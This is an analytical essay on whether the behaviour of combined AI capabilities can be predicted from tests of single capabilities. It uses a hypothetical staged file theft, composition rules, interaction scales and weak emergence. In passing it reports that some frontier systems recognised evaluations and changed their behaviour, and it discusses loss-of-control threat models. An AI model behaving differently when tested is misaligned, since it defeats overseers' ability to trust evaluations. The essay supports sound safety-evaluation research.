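# Interaction and unpredictability when AI capabilities combine

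## The two claims about combined AI capabilities

Much of the evidence in AI safety comes from tests of single abilities, such as how well a system plans or how well it breaks into computers. The gravest harms would require several abilities at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, a loss of human control would require systems to use multiple capabilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in real-world conditions. To judge that danger from tests of single abilities, people need some way to infer how those abilities would work together. People who doubt that a reliable way exists tend to conflate two claims. The first is that the effect of a combination is not the sum of the separate effects. The second is that nobody can infer the behaviour of the combination from the parts at all.

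Suppose a developer wants to know whether its AI system could steal files from a company. It tests the system separately for planning, computer intrusion and persuasion, with 100 trials of each, and decides beforehand that 50 successes on any one test would count as dangerous. The system scores below 50 on all three. The developer then lets it use the three abilities together in a staged theft from a mock company. Here the danger level is only 5 successes, because each success is a completed theft rather than a demonstration of one ability that a theft requires.

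| Test | What the system must do | Successes in 100 trials | Danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Keep a long office task on course to the end | 40 | 50 |
| Computer intrusion | Break into a company server from outside | 30 | 50 |
| Persuasion | Talk an employee into giving up a login | 25 | 50 |
| All three together | Steal files from the mock company | 9 | 5 |

The choice of abilities follows the literature. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists, lists planning, persuasion and cyber attacks among the capabilities a system could use to undermine human control.

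A *capability* here is something an AI system can do at a measurable level, regardless of how the system works internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines the capabilities it lists purely by observable outputs and their effects. A *component test* measures one capability, or a few together, but not the full combination. The first three rows of the table are component tests, and the last row is an *end-to-end test*, which measures the full combination on the whole task.

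To forecast the end-to-end result from component tests, the developer needs a *composition rule*, which gives the result for a combination from the results for its parts. Suppose that success at one of the three abilities does not change the chances of success at the others. If the theft requires all three, the system should succeed with probability 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3 times in 100. If any one of them were enough, the probability would be 1 − (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75), or about 0.69. The developer cannot choose between these forecasts without knowing how the task uses the abilities.

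### What each claim says about the case

The figure of 3 in 100 is a baseline, the result to expect if the parts do not interact. The first claim is that the combined effect differs from this baseline. People usually say that the whole differs from "the sum of its parts", but when a task needs every part, the right baseline for the chance of success is a product. The claim is true in the invented case, where the system succeeds three times as often as multiplication predicts. This matters in practice because 3 in 100 is below the danger level and 9 in 100 is above it.

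The second, much stronger claim is that no rule applied to what the developer knows about the parts would have given the right answer. For example, if two systems have identical results on every component test but different results on the staged theft, no rule based only on those component results can be right about both systems.

Nothing in the case so far shows that the second claim is true. Suppose the developer runs one more component test, in which the system starts with an employee's login and breaks into the server in 90 trials out of 100 instead of 30. Persuasion makes intrusion easier because a persuaded employee supplies the login. The developer can replace the old figure with the new one and multiply again: 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.09. This equals the end-to-end result, so the developer could have calculated that result without staging the theft. The combined effect differs from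 the baseline but is still predictable from tests of the parts, provided that one of those tests covers two capabilities together.

In a single case, the second claim can also be true while the first is false. The staged theft might have succeeded exactly 3 times in 100 even though nobody had good reason to expect multiplication to work. Over many systems and tasks, however, the second claim implies the first, because if end-to-end results always matched the baseline, the baseline would be a reliable way to predict them. The first claim does not imply the second, so even extensive evidence that capabilities interact does not establish that the results are unpredictable.

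If only the first claim is true, researchers need a better composition rule. They can look for the capabilities that help or hinder one another, measure those effects, and forecast the whole system's behaviour before anybody runs it on the full task. If the second claim is true, no such rule can be found, and money spent looking for one is wasted. The developer then has to run the end-to-end test to find out how the system behaves.

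That is tolerable for a theft from a mock company, but not for a *first critical try*, the first use of a system in conditions where a failure could not be corrected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that existential risks call for prevention because humanity cannot learn from a catastrophe that ends its prospects and then build better safeguards. A staged test beforehand helps only to the extent that it resembles real use, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run tests whose results carry over well to the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the successor to the statement by Song and colleagues,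 adds that some leading systems have recognised when they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour accordingly. So a developer who accepts the second claim may have to face the first critical try with no forecast and only a test that may not resemble real use. A developer who accepts just the first claim is in that position only if researchers fail to find the composition rule in time.

### Unpredictable to whom, from what, and in what detail

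Writers often state the second claim by calling combined behaviour "unpredictable". The word needs more detail to have a definite meaning, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people filling in different details.

The word "unpredictable" doesn't specify who is doing the predicting. An outside inspector may be unable to forecast the staged theft because the developer hasn't disclosed the login test. This kind of ignorance is common, and disclosure would fix it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of what developers know about their products remains proprietary. But it also says that developers themselves cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, a problem that calls for research rather than disclosure. A philosopher may mean something stronger, that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time could not work out the result,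 in which case neither disclosure nor research would help. A regulator should respond differently to each of these situations, though all three are called "unpredictable".

Whether a result can be predicted depends on the evidence available as much as on who is predicting. The developer could not have forecast 9 thefts in 100 from the three original scores, but could have done so with the login test added. A record of ten earlier systems, each of which succeeded at the theft about three times as often as multiplication predicted, would also have let it forecast the eleventh without understanding why the factor was three. The trained model itself would provide still more evidence, since the developer can read every number inside it. Anyone who claims that the whole is unpredictable "from the parts" needs to specify which of these things count as knowledge of the parts.

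*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that evaluation results may depend substantially on how people configure a system, including its tools, memory and external interfaces, and recommends that evaluators document all of this. If the developer ran the intrusion test without a web browser and the staged theft with one, it would learn very little about combination from a surprising end-to-end result, because the forecast would have failed for lack of evidence about the browser.

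Most claims of unpredictability are much easier to defend for the exact sequence of actions than for a rate or a threshold. Nobody could predict which employee the system will write to, or in what words, but it might still be possible to forecast how often the theft succeeds. A person deciding whether to release the system may only need to know whether that rate is above or below 5%. However, a developer might forecast the average rate very well and still miss a rare action far worse than theft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the related point that the worst behaviour evaluators find in a system is only a lower bound on the worst it could do.

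The word "unpredictable" obscures the differences between three views of combined capabilities. The first is that capabilities interact according to a rule that researchers can learn from a limited number of tests and then apply to untested combinations. The second, which philosophers call weak emergence, is that the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their arrangement, but researchers can discover it only by running or simulating the system. The third, strong emergence, is that nobody could deduce the behaviour of the whole from the parts, even with complete knowledge of them and unlimited computing power.

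### Which claim recent documents make

Recent writing on AI risk widely recommends that evaluators look at capabilities together, but is much less clear about which of the two claims supports that advice.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are a good example because they go as far as writing down an equation. They advise evaluators to examine individual capabilities and also the interaction of those capabilities in the deployed system, on the ground that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. This is very nearly the invented case. They then express the potential of an autonomous system to cause consequential effects as

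Π = g(C, A, X, P, S),

where C stands for capability, A for autonomy, X for access to the outside world, P for persistence over time and S for strategic competence. The function g is just where a composition rule would go, and Sienicki and Sienicki openly leave it unspecified. They do not assume that the five factors are independent, or that every one of them must be high, or even that raising one of them always raises the danger. To write g at all suggests that the result depends on the factors in some definite way, which would fit the first claim. But a definite dependence is also compatible with the view that one must run the system to discover it. The equation names the factors that a rule would have to cover and gives no reason to think that anyone could, or could not, find the rule.

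Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) come closer to a definite position in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they criticise methods that examine capabilities in isolation because they miss interactions among the many factors that produce harm, including attackers and their targets. They say an evaluator using such methods may overestimate or underestimate the risk. They also say that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". The forecast of 3 thefts in 100 came from the same assumption. Dropping it takes a lot of work, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated and a model with ten parameters has forty-five.

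All of this belongs with the first claim. The problem Jackson and colleagues describe is a shortage of data and of good model structure, and one of the approaches they compare, the Bayesian network, represents how the probability of one event depends on others. Such work would make little sense to anyone who believed that no composition rule could exist. But they also write that the generality of AI systems allows novel failure modes that are difficult to enumerate, which is a different worry. A network can represent how theft depends on persuasion only if somebody has thought to include persuasion, and a rule built from a list of failures does not cover a failure that nobody has listed. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they regard this as a limit on present models or on any possible model, so it is unclear whether their worry amounts to the second claim.

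Experts are also uncertain about which combinations would be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they disagree about exactly what combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to integrate capability assessment results into broader risk models. Neither statement specifies whether researchers have yet to find a rule or no rule exists.

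Uuk and colleagues are the most explicit about the gap. They reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that bear on loss of control, including strategic deception, persuasion and self-replication, and rated the quality of the evidence for each property separately. They declined to combine the ratings into an estimate for loss of control itself, for two reasons. The scenarios they drew on treat the properties as necessary contributors, but nobody has shown that all of them together would be sufficient, and "no validated model specifies how they combine". That was the right decision with only the separate ratings to work from. It does not support either of the two claims, however, because a field that had only begun to look for a composition rule would lack a validated one whether or not one existed. Uuk and colleagues list the absence of joint modelling among their study's limitations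 and say that such modelling would raise methodological questions beyond the scope of a first attempt. This suggests that they think it could be done, but they offer no argument that it could.

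## The view that combined effects interact but follow a learnable rule

Chemists, engineers and doctors routinely predict combined effects that differ from the sum of the separate ones. If AI capabilities combine in a similar way, the first claim about the staged theft is true and the second is false. The case for this view draws on research much older than AI.

### Effects that do not add up are ordinary

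When one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, used the term "Composition of Causes" for all cases in which the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. He included cases where the sum is easy to miss. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, but each has had its full effect.

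Mill contrasted these cases with chemistry. Water has none of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. He wrote that chemists could not foresee the result of a new combination without trying it, "at least in the present state of our knowledge". But he added that the laws of a compound may still follow from the laws of its elements "according to a fixed principle". He gave examples that chemists had already found, such as the rule that two soluble salts in solution exchange components whenever this can produce an insoluble compound. A chemist who knows this rule can predict the result of mixing two salts that nobody has mixed before, even though the result is not the sum of the salts' separate properties.

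Mill suggested that researchers could build such a science by learning the new laws from "some moderate number of not very complex combinations" and then applying them to more complicated ones. He said the laws of life could never be deduced from the ingredients alone, but he thought the complicated facts of life might all follow from simpler laws of life, which researchers could discover by studying simple living combinations.

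Later writers made the two claims easier to confuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, G. H. Lewes introduced the term "emergent" in 1875 for effects that cannot be calculated by adding or subtracting their causes. An effect can be emergent in this sense and still follow from an exact formula, because formulas can use other operations.

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, worked out what it would take for a property of a whole to be nothing more than an aggregate of the properties of its parts. He gives four conditions:

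1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property, and not its kind.
3. Taking the whole apart and putting it back together leaves the property unchanged.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

The mass of a heap of stones passes all four tests for practical purposes, but the heap's stability fails because it depends on which stone rests on which. Volume fails when one substance dissolves in another. Wimsatt marks only mass as truly aggregative in his table of examples, though he adds in the text that energy, momentum and net electric charge also qualify. Mill thought that causes usually compose and that chemistry was the exception. Wimsatt finds nearly the reverse because he applies a stricter standard, requiring a property to survive every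 physically possible way of dividing and rearranging the system.

Many things that fail Wimsatt's conditions are still easy to predict. His own example is an electronic oscillator, which an engineer can make by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts oscillates alone, but circuit theory gives the frequency from their properties. When the resistance is small, the frequency is close to 1/(2π√(LC)), where L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance, so an engineer can predict that quadrupling L will halve the frequency.

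Wimsatt would still call the oscillation emergent, because he regards emergence as the failure of one or more of his four conditions. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, reports that most scientists use the word in much the same way, for properties that depend on how the parts are organised. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, objects that this definition makes nearly everything emergent, since "except for mass, almost nothing is really aggregative". Whichever of them is right about the word, an evaluator who finds that an AI system's combined result isn't the sum of its separate results has found something true of almost every organised system, including many that engineers predict to several decimal places.

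### The size of an interaction depends on the scale

To say how far a combined result departs from a sum, one needs a formula. Let v stand for the chance that a system completes some task, and let A and B be two capabilities that a developer can add or withhold. The developer measures the chance with neither capability, with each alone and with both. The interaction between A and B is then

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

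Adding A alone changes the chance by v(A) − v(none), and adding B alone changes it by v(B) − v(none). If neither change depended on the other, the chance with both would be v(none) plus the two changes, or v(A) + v(B) − v(none). This is the additive baseline, and the interaction is v(AB) minus that baseline.

Suppose the four results are v(none) = 0.01, v(A) = 0.05, v(B) = 0.10 and v(AB) = 0.50. The additive baseline is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.14, so the interaction is 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. The success rate with both capabilities is more than three times the baseline, and an evaluator might well call it a surprising leap.

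The interaction disappears when the same numbers are compared as ratios. A multiplies the chance of success by 5, from 0.01 to 0.05, and B multiplies it by 10. Together they multiply it by 50, which is 5 × 10. The product baseline is v(A) × v(B) / v(none), or 0.05 × 0.10 / 0.01 = 0.50, and the observed result matches it. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, replacing each v with its logarithm makes the interaction formula give exactly zero.

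A simple task with two steps would produce these numbers. With neither capability, the system passes each step with probability 0.1, so it completes the task with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Capability A raises the chance of passing the first step to 0.5, and capability B raises the chance of passing the second to 1. The chance of completing the task is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 with A alone, 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 with B alone, and 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 with both. Neither capability helps with the other's step, so the interaction of 0.36 arises entirely because the task requires both steps.

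The developer could even have calculated the interaction before testing the combination. When the product rule holds, a little algebra turns the interaction formula into

[v(A) − v(none)] × [v(B) − v(none)] / v(none),

which here is 0.04 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 0.36. Every number in it comes from a test without the combination. The expression is also positive whenever both capabilities raise the chance of success, so a product rule always looks like synergy to somebody who expected a sum. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves this for pairs of risk factors for disease, and shows that it also holds when the joint effect exceeds the product.

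Besides probabilities and their logarithms, statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for each of these three scales, and the invented results show why this is necessary.

| Scale | Chance expected with both capabilities if they do not interact | Observed chance | Interaction on that scale |
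|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Logarithm of the odds | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A change of scale has the same effect on data with random noise. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 observations of a quantity that depends on two factors through an exponential function. The interaction between the factors is statistically significant in a regression on the raw quantity, but in a regression on its logarithm the estimated interaction is −0.018 with a standard error of 0.031, which is consistent with no interaction.

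In real data, the sign of the interaction can depend on whether the baseline is additive or multiplicative. Teaching slides from the University of California, San Francisco (2017) give a risk of 0.0011 for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.0067 for asbestos alone, 0.0095 for smoking alone, and 0.0450 for both. By the interaction formula, the joint risk is 0.0299 above the additive baseline. But it is below the product baseline, which is 0.0067 × 0.0095 / 0.0011, or about 0.058. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the two exposures reinforce each other, and another that they partly offset each other.

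Epidemiologists have argued for decades about whether to measure interaction on an additive or a multiplicative scale, and *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) evaluates the arguments on each side. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) reports a consensus that researchers should judge biological interaction by comparing the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. Yet when the paper fits two common multiplicative models to an example that several textbooks use to illustrate such interaction, the results show no departure from multiplication.

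The best scale depends on its use. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe an argument for using the additive scale in public health, which is that the costs of a decision correspond to the number of cases it causes or prevents. The same argument applies to a developer deciding whether to release a system, because the harm depends on the number of thefts, not its logarithm. To make the forecast, though, the developer can use any scale on which the rule is simple and then convert the answer back. On the logarithmic scale, the forecast for the invented system takes a single addition, and the result converts to 0.50, which is the figure that matters for the decision.

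### Many parts and few tests

A developer can test a pair of capabilities together, but as more capabilities are added, the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. Each capability is either present or absent, so k capabilities have 2^k combinations, including the one with no capabilities. Ten capabilities have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

The interaction formula extends to any number of parts. For three it is

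v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none),

and in general one takes the result for the full set, subtracts the results for all sets with one part missing, adds back those with two parts missing, and so on with alternating signs. Mathematicians call this inclusion and exclusion. If m(T) stands for the interaction that belongs to a set of parts T, the result for any combination S is the sum of m(T) over every set T that S contains:

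v(S) = Σ m(T), for all T contained in S.

This is the Möbius expansion. Its first term is the result with no parts. The next terms are the separate effect of each part, then an interaction for each pair, each group of three, and so on. The *order* of an interaction is the number of parts in its group.

The expansion has 2^k terms for 2^k combinations, so it can fit any results exactly and predicts nothing by itself. It becomes useful when the interactions above some order are zero or too small to matter. The developer can then drop those terms, estimate the rest from tests of small groups, and add them up to forecast the results of untested combinations.

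Suppose a system earns a score out of 100 on a long task. It scores 10 with none of three capabilities, 20 with A, 25 with B and 15 with C, so the separate effects of A, B and C are 10, 15 and 5. With pairs, it scores 50 for AB, 25 for AC and 40 for BC. The pair interactions are 50 − 20 − 25 + 10 = 15 for AB, zero for AC and 10 for BC. If the three capabilities have no further interaction as a group, the score with all of them should be 10 + 10 + 15 + 5 + 15 + 0 + 10 = 65. Adding only the separate effects to the starting score would have given 40. The capabilities therefore interact strongly, but the developer still has a definite forecast for an untested combination. An actual score of 90 would mean that the three capabilities have an additional interaction of 25 as a group, which could not have been predicted from tests of one or two capabilities.

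With only three capabilities, leaving out the last term saves a single test. The saving becomes enormous as the number of capabilities grows.

| Capabilities | Tests of every combination | Tests needed if no interaction involves more than two | Tests needed if no interaction involves more than three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 56 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 1,351 |

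The third column counts one test with no capabilities, one for each capability and one for each pair. For ten capabilities, that is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 tests, which is a lot of work, but an organised group of evaluators could do it. In this precise version of Mill's suggestion, researchers study a moderate number of simple combinations and then use the expansion to calculate the complicated ones.

Whether the higher-order terms are small is an empirical question, because the expansion allows for a task in which only the complete set of parts has any effect. Researchers in genetics, drug testing and software have studied the question by measuring those terms.

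The choice of scale also changes how many orders of interaction there are. Suppose each of three capabilities multiplies a 1% chance of success by 3. The chance is 0.03 with any one of them, 0.09 with any two and 0.27 with all three. On the probability scale, each capability has a separate effect of 0.02, each pair has an interaction of 0.04, and the group of three has an interaction of 0.08. Because the terms grow with the order, a developer who left out the three-way interaction would forecast 0.19 instead of 0.27. On the logarithmic scale there are no interactions, so tests of single capabilities are enough to predict the combined effect. A developer who finds large high-order interactions therefore has reason to try another scale before giving up on prediction.

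### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Product rules come up so often in discussions of AI because many tasks consist of steps that all have to go right. If a task has n steps and the system passes them with probabilities p₁, p₂, … , pₙ, the product baseline for the whole task is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This calculation gave the figure of 3 thefts in 100 for the staged theft. Unlike the formula for capabilities A and B, it does not divide by v(none), because each p is the chance of passing one step, whereas each v was the chance of completing the whole task. Under this rule, modest, unsurprising improvements at every step can produce a large improvement on a long task.

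Multiplying the chances of passing each step gives the correct overall chance only if each one stays the same whether or not the system has passed the other steps. Wimsatt illustrates this assumption with an animal jumping through a series of hoops, where its chance at each hoop does not depend on how it did at the others. The assumption failed in the staged theft because persuasion made intrusion easier.

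Another rule does not need this assumption. The chance of passing every step always equals the chance of passing the first, multiplied by the chance of passing each later step given success at all the steps before it. Evaluators can estimate these conditional chances by starting the system at each step with the earlier ones already complete, as the extra test in the invented case did by giving the system an employee's login. A task with n steps then needs only n tests. The method's weakness is that the evaluator has to set up the right starting point. A system that has talked an employee into giving up a login may also have made that employee suspicious, and a test that simply supplies the login will not include that suspicion.

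Independence can also fail when no step affects any other. Imagine that half of all companies are careless about security and half are careful. The system passes each of three steps with probability 0.9 at a careless company and 0.1 at a careful one. An evaluator who tests each step on a mixture of companies finds a success rate of 0.5 for each and forecasts 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the complete theft. The true rate is the average of 0.9³ = 0.729 and 0.1³ = 0.001, which is 0.365, or nearly three times the forecast. The forecast is too low because successes at all three steps are concentrated at the careless companies. An evaluator who knows this can easily correct it by multiplying the probabilities within each kind of company and then averaging the results.

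In both cases, a departure from the product baseline gives the developer something specific to look for, either a step that changes the conditions for a later one or a circumstance that makes several steps easy at once. People who get a wrong answer from a composition rule can often find out why and write a better rule, which is probably the strongest practical argument for the view that interactions are learnable.

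### Rules that fail outside the range of the tests

A rule can fit every result so far and still fail on the next one. In the two-step task, suppose a third capability, C, triples the chance of passing the first step, from 0.1 to 0.3. With C alone, the system completes the task with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The product rule fitted the earlier results perfectly, but for all three capabilities together it gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.03 / 0.01² = 1.5, which is impossible. Capability A has already raised the chance of passing the first step to 0.5, so C cannot triple it. Because A and C both improve the same step, each limits how much the other can add, but none of the earlier tests combined them.

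A rule may just as easily give a plausible wrong answer as an impossible one, and a plausible answer gives the developer no warning that something is wrong. Wimsatt's example is a chain of amplifiers, each strengthening an electrical signal by a fixed ratio. The total amplification is the product of the ratios, the order of the amplifiers makes no difference, and engineers use the decibel scale to turn the multiplication into addition. Wimsatt counts this as a case that meets all four of his conditions, but it does so only for ideal amplifiers in a single line. A real amplifier does not respond to signals that are too weak and runs out of power for signals that are too strong, so outside a certain range the ratios change and the order begins to matter. Connecting some of the amplifiers side by side also breaks the product rule. Engineers cope with this because they know the range over which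 their amplifiers' ratios stay fixed. Nobody has yet published a comparable range for combinations of AI capabilities.

A rule can fail more severely, as in Mill's example of a body that expands with a certain quantity of heat, melts with twice as much, and decomposes with three times as much. Someone who had measured only the expansion could fit an excellent rule to it, but the rule would not predict melting. The worry for AI is that developers can safely test only weaker systems or milder tasks, and then have to extend the rule to stronger systems and more dangerous tasks. A rule that works well among the tested combinations is good evidence about untested combinations of similar strength, but much weaker evidence about a system far outside that range, and the first critical try may involve such a system.

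Even the general form of the rule can depend on circumstances. Wimsatt discusses two formulas by the biologist Richard Levins for how well an organism does in an environment made up of different patches. If the patches are small, the organism experiences their average, and its overall fitness is a weighted sum of its fitness in each. If they are large, it has to survive each one in turn, and its overall fitness is a weighted product. For an organism with fitness 0.9 in one kind of patch and 0.1 in the other, and equal amounts of both, the sum gives 0.5 and the product gives √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Wimsatt imagines a checkerboard of squares that are alternately freezing and very hot. A water buffalo can cross squares 10 metres wide because its large body averages out the temperatures, but a fruit fly dies before it reaches the other side of one. The environment is the same for both animals, but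 the sum applies to the buffalo and the product to the fly. Wimsatt concludes that judging a composition rule requires examining the approximations behind its equation as well as the equation itself.

### Rescaling after the fact proves little

A change of scale can remove an interaction, but when there are only two capabilities, finding such a scale does not show that a developer has found the rule. If each capability raises the result and both together raise it further, some increasing rescaling will always make the interaction exactly zero, whatever the four results are. One can assign 0 to the result with neither capability, any two positive values in the right order to the results with one, and the sum of those values to the result with both. Finding a scale that makes four results additive is therefore almost no evidence that the same scale will work for a fifth.

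Smoking and asbestos provide a real example, because more than one research group has measured their joint effect. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study of lung cancer by Gustavsson and colleagues in *Interpretation of Interaction*. The table compares that study's results with the figures from UCSF, giving every risk as a multiple of the risk for people with neither exposure.

| Source of the figures | Asbestos alone | Smoking alone | Both | Expected if the effects add | Expected if they multiply |
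|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | 6.1 | 8.6 | 40.9 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| Berrington de González and Cox | 10.2 | 21.7 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 221.3 |

In the first row, the joint risk is fairly close to the product and about three times the sum. In the second, it is much closer to the sum and about a fifth of the product. A researcher who chose the logarithmic scale based on the first row would have badly overestimated the joint risk in the second. Some of the difference may come from how the studies defined exposure, or from chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the figure of 43.1 runs from 20.1 to 88.6. Even so, the combined effect of two well-known causes of disease, each with a large effect, did not follow one simple rule across the two rows.

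Some interactions cannot be removed by any rescaling. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of one type of hormone replacement therapy and cancer of the lining of the womb. Among women of normal weight, those who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who never had. Among obese women, those who had used it had 0.67 times the risk. An increasing rescaling keeps larger numbers larger, so it cannot turn a rise and a fall into two equal changes. Similarly, if a capability helped an AI system on its own but hindered it in combination with another, no increasing rescaling could remove the interaction.

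Such a reversal is still compatible with a learnable rule. A doctor who knows the figures can predict the direction of the effect for a new patient from the patient's weight, provided that the pattern holds in the patient's population. The rule only has to keep the second-order term of the expansion. Berrington de González and Cox also advise against using a scale that is hard to understand just to make effects additive, and they warn that counting only reversals as true interactions would overlook important ones. The developer wants to forecast new results, and a rule with an interaction term may do that better than a rule on a contrived scale where the term disappears.

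To test a rule, the developer should choose the scale and the highest order of interaction before looking at the results to be forecast. Three capabilities have eight combinations, including the one with no capabilities. A rule with no interactions on a fixed scale uses four of the results, one with no capabilities and one for each capability alone, to predict the other four. These are *blind predictions* in the strict sense if the developer writes them down before testing those four combinations. Each prediction can show that the rule is wrong, and with ten capabilities there would be 1,013 of them.

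## The view that combined behaviour can be found out only by running the system

A developer who has a composition rule can forecast how a combination will behave without testing it, but for some systems this may be impossible. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) defined this possibility precisely. He considers a system made of parts, with a rule for how each part's state changes from one moment to the next. A fact about the whole, such as whether it keeps growing, is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from that rule and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that enters or leaves the system later, and the result of each chance event if the rule involves chance. To simulate the system, one applies the rule to every part, records the new states, and repeats until the answer appears.

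The frequency of Wimsatt's electronic oscillator is not weakly emergent in this sense, because a formula gives it directly.

Bedau's forecaster knows exactly how every part responds to its surroundings in every situation. The developer in the invented theft knows far less, and cannot tell from a score of 40 on a planning test how the system plans once it holds a stolen login. If a fact is weakly emergent, even someone with complete knowledge of the parts can find it out only by simulation. But a failed forecast from test scores is not evidence of weak emergence, because the scores leave out most of what a simulation would need.

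### A worked example

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells change together at each step:

- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

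The future of some starting patterns is obvious. A single living cell has no living neighbours and dies. In a two-by-two block, each cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no dead cell beside the block has more than two, so the block never changes. In a vertical strip of three cells, the top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each and die. The middle cell has two and survives, and the dead cells to its left and right have three each and come alive. The strip is now horizontal, and it turns back at the next step by the same rules, so it is vertical after every even number of steps.

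A five-cell pattern called the glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. One can therefore calculate, without running the system, that it will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps.

The R pentomino also has five cells. These are its first two steps, with # for a living cell:

```
 start        step 1       step 2

. . . .      . . . .      . . # .
. . # #      . # # #      . # # .
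. # # .      . # . .      # . . #
. . # .      . # # .      . # # .
```

At the first step, the middle cell has four living neighbours and dies, while two dead cells have exactly three and come alive, leaving six living cells. There are seven after the second step and nine after the third. Each step is easy to work out, but no repetition appears that would let one predict the rest. The pattern might grow for ever, for example by sending out gliders that nothing later destroys.

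Bedau (2003), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, writes that the only way to find out whether a certain pattern in the Game of Life stops growing is to let the game run. After 100 steps the pattern consists of five blocks, a glider, a group of oscillating strips and some unstable clusters. After 150 steps it has three blocks and two gliders, and is still growing irregularly. It settles after 1,103 steps into unchanging and oscillating patterns that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau considers the end of its growth weakly emergent.

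A large result does not by itself make simulation necessary. Bedau also describes a game called Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if it has any living neighbour and living cells never die. A single cell grows into a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells after t steps, so the number of living cells can be calculated without running the game. After 1,103 steps there are 2,207² = 4,870,849 living cells, nearly 900 times as many as the R pentomino's final region could hold.

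Conway also proved that patterns in the Game of Life can form a general-purpose computer. A theorem about what computers can decide then implies that no algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. Even simulation may not answer the question, because a run can show that a pattern has settled but may never show that it won't. However, the theorem rules out only a method that works for all patterns, so any particular pattern might still have a shortcut. In 1997 Bedau claimed only that "as far as anyone knows" the R pentomino has none.

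### Surprise, shortcuts and the amount of simulation

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) uses "weakly emergent" more loosely, for a high-level fact that is unexpected given the principles governing the parts. One of his examples is the formation of gliders in the Game of Life. Few people would expect gliders from the game's rules, but they follow from those rules after a fair amount of calculation, so they are not strongly emergent.

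The two definitions classify some cases differently. A glider's motion may surprise a newcomer, but it takes only four steps to work out, and Bedau says a glider on its own needs no simulation. The reverse happens in a variant Bedau calls 2-2 Life, where both birth and survival require exactly two living neighbours. Almost every starting pattern spreads into a random-looking "slime". Finding the exact state of the slime at step 1,000 requires simulating all 1,000 steps, but someone who has watched the game before will not be surprised to see more slime.

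Evaluators who say that an AI system's combined behaviour surprised them have therefore reported weak emergence in Chalmers's sense, and they may have missed a way to predict that behaviour without running the system. In a 1990 note included in the paper, Chalmers calls emergence "a psychological property" because it depends partly on how hard an observer finds it to deduce the system's behaviour from its parts. His core examples there include connectionist networks (an older name for artificial neural networks), and he says that their high-level behaviour can be deduced from their simple units, though perhaps with great difficulty.

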